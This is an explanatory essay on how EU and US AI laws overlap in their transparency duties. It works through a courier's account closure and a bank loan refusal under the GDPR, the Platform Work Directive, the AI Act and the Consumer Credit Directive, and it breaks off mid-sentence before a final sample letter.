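# Overlapping transparency duties in AI law: how they differ, where they leave gaps, and how they could be harmonised

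## What transparency duties are and why several laws impose them

A transparency duty is a legal duty to make information about an AI system available to someone outside the team that runs it. Legislators in the European Union, and more recently in some US states, have put such duties into several laws, at different times and for different reasons. A firm can therefore owe information about a single system to a worker, a business customer, a regulator and the public, each under a different statute.

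Suppose a food courier in Bologna cannot log in to her delivery app because software has scored her recent trips as fraudulent and closed her account. Three EU laws affect what she can find out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the general law on personal data, lets her ask for meaningful information about automated decisions that concern her. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, requires the platform to give her written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. It also requires a human to make such decisions, so a closure by software alone breaches it. The AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence, lets her ask what part a high-risk system played in the decision. A high-risk system falls under the Act's strict rules because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. That right has little effect yet, because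 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the strict rules for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027.

Software sometimes gets such decisions wrong. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own accounts from one American state, so they don't give an error rate for Europe, but they suggest why workers should be told the reason for a decision.

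### Four things that laws call transparency

The courier wants to know why this decision went against her. A duty to tell her is an explanation duty, because it is owed to a particular person and concerns a particular decision that affected her.

A notice is more general. It tells the public, or a group such as all of a platform's couriers, that a system exists and roughly what it does, and a firm can issue it before anyone has come to harm. Documentation passes between businesses. One form, which the AI Act calls "instructions for use", is the information a supplier gives the firm using its system about what the system is for and how to use it properly. A report goes to an authority, on request or after something has gone wrong. Disclosure duties are duties to publish, notify or hand over these kinds of information when it does not concern one person's case.

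A single article can contain several of these duties. Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform must give couriers a concise description of its automated systems and give their representatives a comprehensive and detailed one. It must also give the detailed description to couriers and national authorities who request it.

Legal scholars disagree about how much weight transparency rules should give to individuals and to oversight bodies. Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, compares what the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries) offer to each. Söderlund concludes that transparency towards individuals remains relevant but that enforcement depends on the information that reaches the authorities. Makauskaite-Samuole (2025), in *Transparency in the Labyrinths of the EU AI Act*, also finds that most documentation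 and auditing under the AI Act serves supervisors, but considers this a defect because it leaves the public passive and without rights to participate.

Explanations to individuals and oversight by authorities are both useful. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems, as Simet and Bacciarelli recount. An authority can examine how a system treats thousands of drivers, which no single driver's letter of reasons will show. But an authority with limited staff has to know where to look, and complaints from people who have received bad reasons can help. Söderlund concedes part of this point, saying that the value of the authorities' powers depends on their independence, their resources and their willingness to use them.

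### Four families of law

Data protection law protects the individual whose data a firm uses. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers the processing of personal data in any industry and with any technology. The courier has rights under it because the platform holds data about her, not because she is a worker. The GDPR imposes no duties on firms for systems that process no personal data.

Platform work law protects workers and their representatives. Simet and Bacciarelli estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The Platform Work Directive aims to settle whether they are employees and to make "algorithmic management", the use of software to assign, price and judge work, transparent and subject to human oversight. Its rules on algorithms also cover people without an employment contract, which matters because platforms often treat couriers as self-employed. Unlike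 the GDPR, it gives representatives their own right to information, so a union can question the system before it has closed anyone's account.

Product safety law protects the user of a product. Since 2008 the EU has based these laws on a common template, the New Legislative Framework. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025) lists thirty such laws, covering toys, lifts, medical devices and other products. The manufacturer checks the product against the rules, prepares a technical file and puts the CE marking on the product, which makes the manufacturer responsible for compliance. The user sees the marking and the instructions, while the manufacturer keeps the file available for the authorities.

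AI-specific law has the widest set of beneficiaries: people affected by a system, firms that build on someone else's model, authorities and the public. The AI Act takes its mechanisms from product safety law and adds the protection of fundamental rights. Graux and colleagues describe it as product legislation, a fundamental rights instrument and a tool of innovation policy all at once, and attribute much of its difficulty to that mixture. The US state laws of this kind require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish safety information. These laws benefit the public at large and give an individual like the courier no claim of her own.

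Several transparency duties can apply to one program because it falls into several legal categories. The program that scored the courier processes personal data, manages a worker and is an AI system. The legislature also chose to let these laws apply alongside each other. The AI Act leaves data protection law untouched, and the Platform Work Directive preserves workers' rights under other EU acts. Some sectors also have their own rules. *The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations* (Hacker, 2024) examines how the AI Act interacts with existing law in finance, medicine and the car industry.

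### Controller, provider and deployer

Each family also has its own name for the party that must supply the information. In data protection law, the main duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. The AI Act divides duties by a firm's place in the supply chain. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

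If the courier's platform bought its fraud software from a software company, the platform is both controller and deployer, and the software company is the provider. If the platform wrote the software for its own use, it is controller, deployer and provider. If the software company built its product on a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks and be built into other firms' systems), the model's developer is also a provider, with duties of its own. One closed account may therefore involve three companies, although the courier deals only with the platform.

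The documentation that businesses pass to each other therefore matters even to people who never read it. The platform must explain a decision to the courier, but the software house may be the only one that knows how the score works, and the platform cannot pass on information it never received. Makauskaite-Samuole notes that the AI Act gives providers wide discretion over what they share with the firms that use their systems.

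### Regulations and directives

The GDPR and the AI Act are EU regulations, so they apply directly in every member state without national legislation. A directive instead sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own law, a step called transposition. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive partly because the national laws transposing it had diverged.

The Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to implement it. On the eve of the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready, while eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reported the day after the deadline that all the others had missed it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU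 pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can also take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistle-blowers late.

Workers lose protection when a state is late to implement the directive. A courier in Berlin has the same GDPR rights as one in Bologna, but no German law implements the directive, and an untransposed directive does not, as a rule, bind a private company. Even when every state has acted, national laws will differ, because the directive sets a minimum and states may go further. Regulations are more uniform, but some differences remain. Graux and colleagues observe that national data protection authorities already differ in how strictly they apply one of the GDPR's central tests, on when a firm's own interests justify using personal data.

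### Overlap, inconsistency and gap

Fragmentation occurs when several laws, written separately and enforced by different bodies, govern the same conduct. It causes three kinds of problems, which people who complain about red tape tend not to distinguish.

Two laws overlap when they require the same actor to provide the same or similar information. The GDPR and the Platform Work Directive, for example, both require the courier's platform to tell her who receives her personal data. She gets the information either way, and the harm is the cost of producing it twice. The EU legislature recognises such costs. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* records that the legislature changed how the AI Act applies to machinery because the Act and the machinery rules together might lead to overlaps.

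An inconsistency arises where two laws require information on the same matter but differ on content, recipient or timing. The platform rules require written reasons for the courier whether or not she asks, whereas the AI Act requires an explanation only on request. A firm that gives explanations only on request will therefore break the platform rules whenever a courier doesn't ask. It can satisfy both laws once it notices the difference, but it may miss it, especially where the laws use the same words. "High risk" in the GDPR depends on how likely and how severe the harm from a particular use of data is, while in the AI Act it is a fixed legal category. Graux and colleagues point out that one system can therefore be high-risk under one law and not under the other.

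A gap is conduct that falls within the laws' stated purposes but that none of them covers. Suppose a manager in Berlin reads the software's score, genuinely weighs the case and then closes a courier's account. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Platform Work Directive also covers decisions that software merely supports, but Germany has not transposed it. The AI Act's strict rules start only in December 2027. The courier can obtain a copy of her data, but none of the three laws entitles her to the reasons for the closure. This particular gap should close with time.

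Some apparent gaps in one law are covered by another. The Platform Work Directive does not extend its right to reasons and review to people who count as business users of a platform, but a separate EU regulation on platforms and their business users has its own duty to give reasons for closing an account. Other apparent gaps are rights that exist but that firms cannot fulfil. For example, a person may demand the erasure of her data after a model has absorbed it into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and there may be no workable way to remove it. Graux and colleagues treat this as a problem of implementation, since the law does cover the case.

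Confusing the three leads to bad fixes. Someone who sees only duplication may propose dropping the notice to couriers because the authority already has the same facts. That would save the platform some money, but it would create a gap by leaving the couriers uninformed.

In a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, published in October 2025, Graux and colleagues found that each EU digital law is well targeted on its own but that the laws cause problems in combination. A firm needs rare expertise just to identify its obligations, and it answers to several regulators with different priorities. The laws also share no common logic, because the legislature developed each in relative isolation to address its own problem.

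The finding rests on a comparison of legal texts, not on measured costs, and the study warns that it was too early for definitive evidence on the AI Act's effects. The study also predates the Digital Omnibus on AI and does not cover platform work, where EU lawmakers did link two laws. The authorities that enforce the GDPR also enforce the platform work directive's rules on algorithms, so far as those rules concern data protection, with the same ceiling on fines.

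## Working out which laws apply to a system, and from what date

Transparency duties depend mostly on what an AI system does, so a firm with several systems has to check each one separately. The firm can find most of the laws in the four families by answering seven questions about each system. It needs to answer all seven, even after answering yes to one.

1. Does the system use personal data? If it does, the GDPR applies. Software that scores, ranks or chats with people nearly always uses personal data. Software that looks for cracks in steel usually doesn't, but a no here rules out only the GDPR.
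2. Does it take or support decisions about people? The GDPR has special rules for automated decisions. The AI Act has a list of high-risk uses, Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.
3. Does it manage platform workers? If software monitors couriers or drivers, or helps decide their tasks, pay or accounts, the Platform Work Directive applies through national law, where the member state has transposed it.
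4. Is it part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device? The product's own safety law then applies. The AI Act's strict rules apply as well if the software is a safety component, or is itself the product, and the product needs a safety check by an outside body.
5. Does it talk to people, or produce text, images, audio or video? Article 50 of the AI Act may then require a notice to the user or a mark in the content.
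6. Is it a general-purpose AI model, and how large is it? Providers of such models have duties of their own under the AI Act. Those with the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission and reduce systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). US state laws cover only frontier developers, which they define by computing power and, for the heavier duties, by revenue.
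7. Where are its users? The AI Act binds a provider that puts a system on the EU market even if the provider is based elsewhere, under Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes marked. The GDPR also reaches foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A Californian developer with customers in Bologna can therefore owe duties under EU and state law at once.

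The second question needs the most care, because the GDPR and the AI Act treat human involvement differently. Genuine review by a manager takes a decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, as it did for the courier in Berlin, but it makes no difference under Annex III of the AI Act. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) explains that only the system's intended purpose counts under the draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so oversight cannot be a reason to treat a system as low-risk. A firm also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting one scoring tool into several small ones, because the draft treats systems that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

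Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider judges this for itself but must still register the system in an EU database. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

Annex III's exclusion for fraud detection doesn't cover the software that scored the courier as fraudulent, although the platform might assume it does. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, sets out the list entry by entry, and the exclusion applies only to credit scoring. Software that evaluates how people behave at work comes under the employment entry, whatever its vendor calls it.

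### One firm, three roles

After finding the laws, a firm has to work out its role under each. Putting its own name on a product can add a role it didn't expect. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a legal blog post, points out that any organisation with a chatbot under its own brand is a provider under Article 50, even when another company made the underlying model.

Suppose the courier's platform offers its couriers a help chatbot that runs on a rented model. The platform is a controller because it decides what happens to the couriers' messages. It is a provider because the chatbot carries its name, so it must make sure that couriers know they are talking to a machine and that the chatbot's output carries a machine-readable mark. It is also a deployer because it uses the chatbot in its business. It will probably depend on the model's developer for the marking, and Data Protection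 Report advises firms to find out what their model suppliers can offer.

A firm's role can differ from system to system, so the platform can be the provider of its chatbot but not of software it buys that carries a vendor's name.

The AI Act has four rows in the table below because its parts start on different dates.

| Law and what triggers it | Who bears the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: use of personal data | Controller | 25 May 2018 |
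| Platform Work Directive: software that monitors platform workers or takes or supports decisions about them | The platform | 2 December 2026, where national law implements it |
| Product safety laws: sale of a regulated product | Mainly the manufacturer | Each law's own date |
| AI Act, general-purpose models: placing a model on the EU market | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
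| AI Act, Article 50: chatbots, AI-made content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older generative systems |
| AI Act, Annex III: a high-risk use | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Annex I: a high-risk system in a regulated product | Provider (often the manufacturer) and deployer | 2 August 2028 |
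| California's frontier AI law: training a very large model | Frontier developer | 1 January 2026 |

### The amended calendar

When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, the rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I systems a year later. According to the recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the articles) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the technical standards that tell providers how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise them were both running late.

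The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion in January 2026 (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They supported simpler procedures but insisted that these must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. They accepted that some of the reasons for a delay were at least partly objective, but were concerned about how it would affect those rights.

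The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once the supporting tools were ready. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final law sets fixed dates instead. This makes planning easier but allows no extra time if the standards are late again. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

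The Omnibus delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which contain the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and the duties of the firms that make or use them. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, 12 months later than planned.

Article 50's application date remained 2 August 2026. The only exception was that providers whose generative systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks in their output.

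Commentators disagree about whether the rest of Article 50 covers older systems. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes as applying to systems that reach the market after 2 August 2026. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, reads them as covering every system in scope, whatever its age, but says content published before that date needs no label (*AI Act update*, 2026). FEDIL's reading fits the text better, because the amended Act gives older generative systems four extra months to meet one part of Article 50, which they would not need if the article did not apply to them.

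A duty can also apply before there is an authority to enforce it. Member states had to name their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025. Nearly a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a limited number had notified the Commission of a contact point, including Italy and Ireland (*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Firms in the other member states are still bound by the duty, and an authority named late may ask about earlier conduct.

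### Systems already on the market

Article 111 contains the transition rules. Under its amended second paragraph, if a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The operators are the provider, the deployer and other firms in the supply chain. The Act's bans on certain practices apply to them regardless.

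The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that if the first unit is early enough to qualify for the exemption, all later units of the same type and model qualify too. If a vendor lawfully sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, an employer who buys an identical copy in 2029 gets a system still outside the high-risk rules. This gives vendors a reason to release a first copy before the deadline.

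Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply with the EU AI Act by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of certain large EU-wide IT systems.

It is much less clear what counts as a significant change. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's note, points out that the Regulation does not define the term. A recital of the original AI Act treats it as equivalent to "substantial modification", which the Act does define, but partly by comparison with the system's first conformity assessment (the check against the Act's requirements before sale). A system that predates the rules will normally not have had one. For software that its vendor retrains every few weeks, the interpretation of "significant change" could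 decide whether the high-risk rules apply at all. A firm that plans to rely on the exemption should at least record the system's design as it stood on the start date.

### Does the right to explanation already apply?

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system. The Omnibus delayed only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the courier could argue that she has had this right since 2 August 2026.

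Formally, she is correct. A&O Shearman give 2 August 2026 as the start date for every remaining provision that the Omnibus did not defer, and Article 86 is one of them. Before the Omnibus, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) also listed Chapter IX among the rules that would start that day. White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) stresses that the deferral is limited to Chapter III. But neither firm discusses Article 86, and the right has a precondition that is easy to miss.

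Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, and it is in the delayed part of Chapter III. The courier could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, so the list should be enough without Article 6.

Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the Omnibus, considered the closely related question of whether Article 86 covers a system that is on the list but that Article 6(3) exempts. They report that most commentators think it does not, because Article 86 still requires a high-risk system, and they agree where the system is exempt at the provider's level. If an exception in Article 6 limits Article 86, Article 86 takes its meaning of "high-risk" from Article 6, not from the list alone. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) likewise defines a high-risk system as one that falls under Article 6. On this view, no system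 can meet Article 86's high-risk requirement before 2 December 2027.

A court might still agree with the courier that the list is enough, but her claim would then fail under Article 111. Her platform's software went into service before 2 December 2027, so the Act applies to the platform as the operator of a high-risk system only if the software's design changes significantly on or after that date. That date is still in the future, so no such change can have happened.

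This second argument has a weakness. The transition rule refers to the application of "this Regulation", not just Chapter III. Read literally, it would also exempt an existing emotion-recognition system from its notice duty under Article 50, although White & Case treat the Article 50 duties as unaffected by the delay. The recital on Article 111 suggests a narrower reading. It says that when a design change ends the exemption, the provider must comply with the provisions "applicable to high-risk AI systems", which implies that the exemption covers only duties that exist because a system is high-risk. On that reading, the exemption would not cover the notice duty for emotion recognition, which does not depend on the high-risk classification, but it would still cover Article 86, which does.

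The mismatch between the two chapters looks like an accident of drafting. Parliament added Article 86 late in the original negotiations. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree with other commentators that it would fit better near Article 26, which contains the deployer's other main duties, including telling people that a high-risk system is involved. Article 26 is in the delayed part, so a right placed beside it would have been delayed too. The negotiators may have noticed that some duties elsewhere depend on Chapter III. A March 2026 draft from Parliament's lead negotiators, published by Table.Briefings (2026), tied the transition rule to the start of "Chapter III and corresponding obligations". The adopted text mentions only Chapter III, so it doesn't settle the point.

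Most likely, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 but does not yet cover any systems. It should start to have an effect on 2 December 2027, for systems that are new to the market or change significantly from then on. A court could disagree, particularly since Wendehorst and Dorffner warn against letting deployers avoid the right by how they describe their use of a system. Until December 2027, the courier has to rely on the GDPR and her country's platform work law.

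### Where scoping goes wrong

Many published calendars are out of date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to 2 August 2028, whereas an earlier version had the Act fully in operation a year sooner. Even guidance written after the Omnibus can be wrong. Data Protection Report's post gives the correct dates for high-risk systems in its text, but the timeline at the end puts the Annex III rules at 2 December 2026 and the Annex I rules at 2 August 2026, so anyone relying on it would think that both sets of rules already apply. The dates can be checked in Article 113 of the amended Act.

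The Omnibus postponed only individual obligations and certain categories of system, as the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte emphasises in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), so it would be a mistake to treat the delay as a repeal. Breaches of Article 50 can already cost a firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as FEDIL notes. The high-risk rules also affect current work. Data Protection Report warns that providers must meet them during development and will find it harder to add the documentation later, so a vendor designing a recruitment tool in 2026 for sale in 2028 should already be preparing its technical file.

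The same package of proposals would amend the GDPR, but in August 2026 Kowalski reported that Parliament was still considering that part. A firm that follows the proposed wording before it becomes law risks breaching the current GDPR.

Other firms stop at the first law they find. A bank that looks up credit scoring in Annex III will see that the AI Act's high-risk rules apply from December 2027 and may conclude that it has another year to comply. In Wendehorst and Dorffner's example of an Austrian credit check, those rules are only a small part of the analysis. The example also covers two credit statutes, anti-discrimination law, data protection law and the AI Act's ban on social scoring, all of which apply before that date.

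## Explaining an automated decision to the person it affects

When a bank refuses a loan because of a credit score, the EU's GDPR, AI Act and Consumer Credit Directive can each require it to explain why. These laws differ on when the duty applies, who bears it and what the explanation must contain, so a letter that satisfies one can fail to satisfy another.

Suppose the courier from Bologna, who now works in a warehouse, asks her bank in March 2028 for a €6,000 loan to buy a used car. The bank's software scores her application, and a minute later the bank emails her a refusal. By then Article 86 of the AI Act should cover the software, which reached the market in January 2028.

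### What the GDPR gives a refused applicant

The GDPR applies first, when she fills in the form. Article 13 requires the bank to tell her how it processes her data when it collects the data from her, and Article 14 does the same for data the bank gets from others, such as a credit agency. If the bank makes automated decisions, both articles also require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for her. The bank writes this notice before it scores her, so the notice can only describe in general terms how the software works.

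After the refusal, she can use the right of access in Article 15 to get a copy of her data. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to information that the GDPR describes in the same words it uses for the notice. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether she could demand the reasons for her own refusal or only the general description again.

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR all refer to Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the customer ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 require information "at least" about such decisions,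 which leaves open whether a firm must also explain a decision that software only assisted.

### When a score is itself the decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, and each company can then say that the other made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this before the EU's Court of Justice in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ after SCHUFA had given it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to court.

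The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated, and the German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected applicants.

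The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ any information about the logic of the score. The lender might owe her that information but generally would not have it. The Court closed this gap by reading Article 22 broadly. Under that reading, an agency may calculate such scores only if one of the three exceptions applies. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's scoring statute provided one, because the statute regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

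Whether the ruling applies depends on how lenders use the score. A 2023 comment on the legal blog Verfassungsblog doubted that a score is clearly a decision and noted that the Court had relied on the German court's description of lending practice. A lender that really weighs the score against payslips and bank statements probably falls outside the ruling, but the Court did not say how often a lender must depart from the score. So lenders have a reason to add a human reviewer. The courier's case is simpler, because her own bank's software refused her outright.

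### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU settled the dispute over Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Yet the information the agency gave CK showed that her credit standing was very good. The agency also told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

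In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had breached the GDPR, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that decision thought the agency had already told CK enough. CK challenged this before another court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which that value stays the same. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the agency's answer.

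The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data the firm used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse the firm from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency gave the phone operator a different score from the one it showed CK, it also had to explain the difference.

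The Court derived all this from the right to contest the decision, since nobody can effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. A firm can test a draft letter by asking whether the reader could use it to dispute the refusal.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally excluded access that would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected the Austrian rule because EU law requires the competing interests to be balanced in each case. A firm that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. But CK had to wait more than five years for this ruling after the first Austrian court found in her favour, in a dispute over a €10 contract. Few applicants will persist for that long, so access will often depend on how quickly authorities deal with secrecy claims.

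### Article 86 and the Consumer Credit Directive

The AI Act's right also covers decisions that people make with the help of software. *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies when a deployer decides "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that these harm her health, safety or fundamental rights, though she need not prove the harm first. It is less clear how much the decision must depend on the software, because a recital of the Act refers to decisions "mainly based" on the output, while the article omits "mainly".

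The bank must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. These elements can include factors that the system did not use, such as a lending rule that an employee applied afterwards.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants courts and firms to read Article 86 of the AI Act in light of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment on the GDPR. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that both laws use the word "meaningful" and that explanations under both exist to help people exercise other rights. An explanation should therefore let someone notice, for example, that a bank had no effective human oversight, and complain to the authority that supervises AI systems.

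This argument is persuasive about how clear an explanation must be, but weaker about how detailed it must be. The Court based the required content of a GDPR explanation on the right to contest the decision. The AI Act gives people a right to complain about breaches of the Act but no right to contest the decision itself, so a court could accept a shorter explanation under Article 86.

The third right comes from the Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers every creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, however much human involvement there was. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, describes three safeguards: a clear explanation, a chance for consumers to give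 their view, and a review of the assessment and its outcome. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and how that processing affected the decision.

The directive treats all three safeguards as forms of human intervention, so a letter that software writes and sends, with no employee to contact, may not comply even if its content is perfect. The details depend on national law. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, concludes that the GDPR and the AI Act need to complement the directive.

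| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based on the output of an Annex III system, even if a person takes it | Any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
| Who must explain | The controller, which may be the credit agency | The deployer, here the bank | The creditor, here the bank |
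| Content | How the firm used her data to reach the result; significance and consequences | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, with the logic, risks and effects of the automated processing |
| Timing | General notice when collecting data; answer within one month of a request, or three in complex cases | On request; no deadline | On request; no deadline in the article |
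| Grounds for refusing | Unfounded or excessive requests; trade secrets and other people's rights, if an authority or court agrees | Exceptions in EU or national law; another EU law already gives the right | None in the article |

The second row can cause problems for the applicant when the bank buys its score from a credit agency. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency owes the GDPR explanation, while the bank owes the other two, so the applicant may have to write to both companies.

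Article 86 sets no deadline. BEUC wants firms to give reasons within a short, fixed time when they refuse an explanation, and to explain significant decisions without being asked.

### When Article 86 gives way

Article 86(3) applies the right to an explanation "only to the extent" that EU law does not already provide it. This wording suggests that the GDPR displaces Article 86 only for information that both laws cover. BEUC instead reads it as excluding Article 86 entirely whenever the GDPR explanation applies.

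The two readings will usually lead to the same letter, because a bank that explains the procedure it actually applied will normally have to reveal the software's role. The readings could differ on elements that don't involve personal data, such as a rule that unsecured loans need a higher score.

Before the Act was adopted, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, argued that the Act's new right to an explanation could still be useful even if the GDPR already contained one. The new right will add little for ordinary consumer loans, since the credit directive covers both automated and assisted decisions.

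Article 86 matters more where a person makes the decision and no special law applies, as when an employer rejects a candidate whom software has ranked low. It could also help some borrowers. If the courier wanted the €6,000 to start a delivery business, the credit directive would not protect her, because she would not be a consumer. If a bank employee then weighed her score and refused the loan, the courier could rely only on Article 86. The same is true of a mortgage applicant, because the directive excludes mortgages.

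### One refusal, four letters

The bank's software adds up points for five facts about an applicant. It approves an unsecured loan at 600 points or more, or at 570 or more if the bank can take the car as security. All the figures are invented.

| Fact | The courier | Points | Change that would have taken her past 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,450 | 130 | €1,800 (165 points) |
| Time in current job | 7 months | 90 | 12 months (130 points) |
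| Monthly loan repayments | €310 | 110 | Under €200 (150 points) |
| Late payments in past year | One | 120 | None (160 points) |
| Age of bank account | 6 years | 125 | |
| Total | | 575 | |

An answer under the GDPR might read:

> Our software refused your loan application, and no employee took part. It gave you 575 points, and you needed 600. It based the score on your income (€1,450 a month), time in your job (seven months), loan repayments (€310 a month), one late payment in the past year and the age of your account. You would have passed with an income of €1,800 a month or a full year in your job.

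The letter lets her check her data and see what would have changed the result. It would still fall short under the credit directive, because it does not mention the risks of scoring or name anyone she can talk to. It would also fall short under Article 86, because it leaves out the rule about security, one of the main elements of the decision.

A letter under Article 86 could be shorter:

> We used an AI system to assess your application. Its score decided the outcome, because we refuse loans without security when the score is below 600 points. No employee reviewed the result. The main elements were your income, your short time in your job, your loan repayments, a recent late payment and the lack of security.

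This explanation reveals the rule about security but not her score or the data behind it, so she could not tell whether the bank had her income right or how close she came. It would not be enough under the GDPR. It would not meet the credit directive either, because it again doesn't state the risks or give her a person to contact.

The credit directive calls for something like this:

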